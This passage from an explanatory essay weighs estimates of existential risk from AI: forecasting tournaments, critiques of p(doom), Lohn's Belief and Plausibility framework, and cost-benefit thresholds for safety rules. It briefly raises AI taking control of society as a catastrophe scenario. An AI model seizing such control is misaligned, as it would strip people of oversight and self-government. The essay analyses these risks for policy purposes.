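| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Four months of discussion did not close the gap between the superforecasters and the experts. Under the conciliatory view, the two groups should have moved much closer together if each regarded the other as equally reliable. But each had a reason to consider itself more reliable. The superforecasters had good records, mostly on questions that resolved within a year or two, and the experts knew the subject. Nobody could say which mattered more, because there is little evidence on whether people who forecast well over short periods also do so over decades. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* cites this lack of evidence as one reason to distrust all the existing forecasts of existential risk.

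The Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group of 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*). The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The gap narrowed by only about 8% in log-odds.

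Some of the remaining gap came from how catastrophe was defined. When the organisers asked instead about more than 60% of humans dying within a five-year period before 2100, the concerned group said 32% and the sceptics said 1%, so the ratio between the groups fell from about 170 to 32. One reader of the results also noted that AI could take control while the economy grew and many people stayed alive, which most of the concerned group would consider a disaster but a definition based on deaths would not count.

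By 2025, some of the tournament's shorter-term questions about AI had resolved. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* reports that across the AI outcomes that happened, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% and the experts 24.6%. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off.

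These averages include only outcomes that happened, so someone who had said 90% to every question about AI progress would score better than either group, however many of the predictions failed. The Olympiad result is also a single event. An observer who had trusted the two groups equally on AI mathematics should give the experts about 79% of the weight after it, since 8.6 / (8.6 + 2.3) = 0.79. Applying the same weight to the forecasts of catastrophe by 2100 would raise the average from 7% to about 10%. But a group can be right about how fast AI learns mathematics and wrong about whether it will kill people, so the average should rise by less than that.

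The checks matter more as evidence about one input, the speed of AI progress. If the superforecasters' low estimates depended on expecting slow progress, they should rise now that progress has been fast. In the 2026 survey, experts put the risk by 2050 about five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. Multiplying the superforecasters' 0.73% by five gives about 3.7%, not far below the tournament experts' 5%. This calculation is crude, because some superforecasters may have expected survival for reasons unrelated to speed, but it suggests that part of the gap was a disagreement about timelines that events have begun to settle. The 2026 panel gave 5% for 2100, compared with 12% from the tournament's AI experts, but the two groups are different people, so the lower figure doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

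### The case against using any number

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore all these estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that the main effect of p(doom) is to make vague fears look rigorous. They reposted the essay in October 2026, saying that the newer estimates were no more rigorous than the old ones. They object to governments limiting what people may do because of numbers that nobody can justify to those people. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

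Narayanan and Kapoor describe three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, one of which is to use a reference class, a set of similar past cases. An insurer can do this, though its estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which similar drivers it counts. Forecasters of political events have more leeway in choosing cases. For AI, people have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps to estimate whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it, which is where most of the uncertainty lies. The same objection applies to both sides of the dispute over defaults, since bridges and rockets are reference classes too.

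The second way is to calculate the probability from a trusted theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because an asteroid is a purely physical system. Sherlock Holmes does it in one story when he gives a two-thirds chance of catching a suspect. He has worked out that the man is searching six busts for a hidden jewel, and the rest of the man's behaviour is predictable. No such theory exists for how AI and society will develop, which leaves personal judgement, and the listener has to trust the forecaster.

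In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, a response to Hubinger's post, Gold (2026) wrote that journalists and other non-technical readers hear "10%" from a head of alignment science and assume it is an expert estimate. But nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. People's estimates also depend on how the question is worded. In one comparison, the median public estimate of existential risk was 5% with one version of the question and 1 in 15 million with another, either because the versions offered different example probabilities or because one asked for odds and the other for percentages.

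In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) questions the purpose of such probabilities. He lists small talk, attention and reputation as common reasons to make predictions, and suspects that exchanging estimates is a poor way to start a discussion about regulation. He tells of planners at a mainframe manufacturer who carefully forecast world demand for computing power. Their forecast might have been accurate, but they had not considered whether people would do that computing on mainframes or laptops. Harford sees a use for forecasts of smaller disasters, which people can check and which may reveal something about the larger ones.

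### Belief and plausibility

Some critics of p(doom) want to replace the single probability with something more informative. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a paper from a Georgetown University think tank, uses the example of someone who has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The person knows that one of the six sides has a star, so the evidence supports rolling a star to a degree of 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Only two sides are known to be blank, so a star is possible to a degree of 4/6, which he calls Plausibility. Someone who assumes that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones would give a probability of 1/3.

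For AI risk, Lohn proposes asking experts for three numbers that add up to 100%: how certain they are that there will be a catastrophe, how certain they are that there will not, and how much they don't know. Belief is the first number, and Plausibility is the first plus the third. The table shows that the same 25% probability can reflect very different states of knowledge. It also includes the pessimist and the sceptic from the earlier examples in Lohn's terms, with the chance that the argument is wrong treated as ignorance.

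| | Certain of catastrophe | Certain of none | Ignorance | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, with no ignorance | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| 25%, with almost total ignorance | 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 0.1% | 99.7% |
| The pessimist | 89.1% | 0.9% | 10% | 89.1% | 99.1% |
| The sceptic | 0.1% | 94.9% | 5% | 0.1% | 5.1% |

The 25% in the second row is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3), which ignores everything unknown. The same calculation for the pessimist gives 89.1 / (89.1 + 0.9) = 99%, the original model output. For one person's argument, the range from Belief to Plausibility covers every answer Ord's formula could give as the fallback goes from 0% to 100%. Lohn's method therefore lets people report their doubt without settling the dispute over defaults.

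Lohn also uses the method to combine witnesses who contradict each other. Mrs Peacock, who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard of a murder, and Miss Scarlett, who is 75% reliable, accuses Professor Plum, so they can't both be reliable. The chance that only Mrs Peacock is reliable is 0.80 × 0.25 = 20%, the chance that only Miss Scarlett is reliable is 0.20 × 0.75 = 15%, and the chance that neither is reliable is 5%. The usual rule discards the impossible case and rescales the rest, which gives a Belief of 50% in Mustard's guilt and 37.5% in Plum's, with 12.5% left for ignorance. Well-known AI researchers also contradict one another, but to apply this rule to them, a policymaker would have to decide how reliable each one is.

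An expert's reliability is hard to judge, and the judgement can change the result a great deal. In one of Lohn's examples, an expert is 20% certain of catastrophe and 80% certain of none. An analyst who considers the expert only 30% reliable turns this into 6% for catastrophe, 24% for none and 70% ignorance. The Plausibility of catastrophe, which is the 6% plus the 70% ignorance, rises from 20% to 76% because the analyst trusts the expert less. This reasonably describes what the analyst knows, but a reader who treated Plausibility as a level of danger would become more alarmed whenever an expert turned out to be unqualified.

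Lohn suggests that policymakers begin by asking two extra questions: how strong is the evidence for a catastrophe, and how strong is the evidence against one? The answers would have distinguished laserfiche, who reported 50% even though every future they could imagine turned out badly, from someone who sees good evidence on both sides.

### What a decision implies

Defenders of probabilities reply that governments can't avoid them, because any decision about AI treats the risk as either large enough to act on or too small. Suppose a safety rule would cost $100 billion and would remove a tenth of the risk of catastrophe, and officials value preventing the catastrophe at $100 trillion. The rule is worth its cost if

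0.1 × *p* × $100 trillion > $100 billion, or *p* > 1%

Officials who accept these figures but reject the rule are acting as if the risk were below 1%, even if they never mention a probability. They also act on an unstated low probability when they spend nothing on defence against an alien invasion. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has not settled on his own estimate of the risk, but he makes a similar calculation in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), where he points out that cutting the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives on average. According to IDM, many existing risk-management frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable.

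Officials often need much less precision about p(doom) than people arguing over it in public seem to assume. The commentator Richard Hanania was discouraged by a survey in which a quarter of AI researchers put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 25% or more. A reader of his essay remarked that 2% and 17% chances of extinction call for very similar policies. Both figures are above the threshold in the example, and officials who know that have no reason to argue over which is right.

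Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all of this and still object. The calculation shows which probabilities would justify the rule, but it gives a company that has to pay for it no reason to believe the true probability is one of them. The other figures may be just as uncertain, especially the claim that the rule would remove a tenth of the risk. So the reply answers anyone who thinks ignoring the estimates is neutral, but it doesn't make the estimates more reliable.

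Officials who do use a published estimate have to check what it assumes. Another of Hanania's readers noted that some optimistic forecasters probably expect governments to restrict AI. If an expert says 0.5% because they expect the safety rule to pass, that estimate isn't a reason to reject the rule. Officials need the probability of catastrophe without the rule, which might be above 1%.

Reporting Belief and Plausibility can show when the choice of a fallback matters. Both ends of the pessimist's range are far above the 1% threshold, so the pessimist supports the rule whatever the fallback. The sceptic's range runs from 0.1% to 5.1%, so the sceptic can't judge the rule without deciding how dangerous AI would be if the sceptical argument failed. With the 10% fallback from the earlier example, the sceptic's probability is 0.6%, so the sceptic opposes the rule. If the rule cost $5 billion,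 the threshold would fall to 0.05%, which is below the sceptic's whole range, and the sceptic would support it too.
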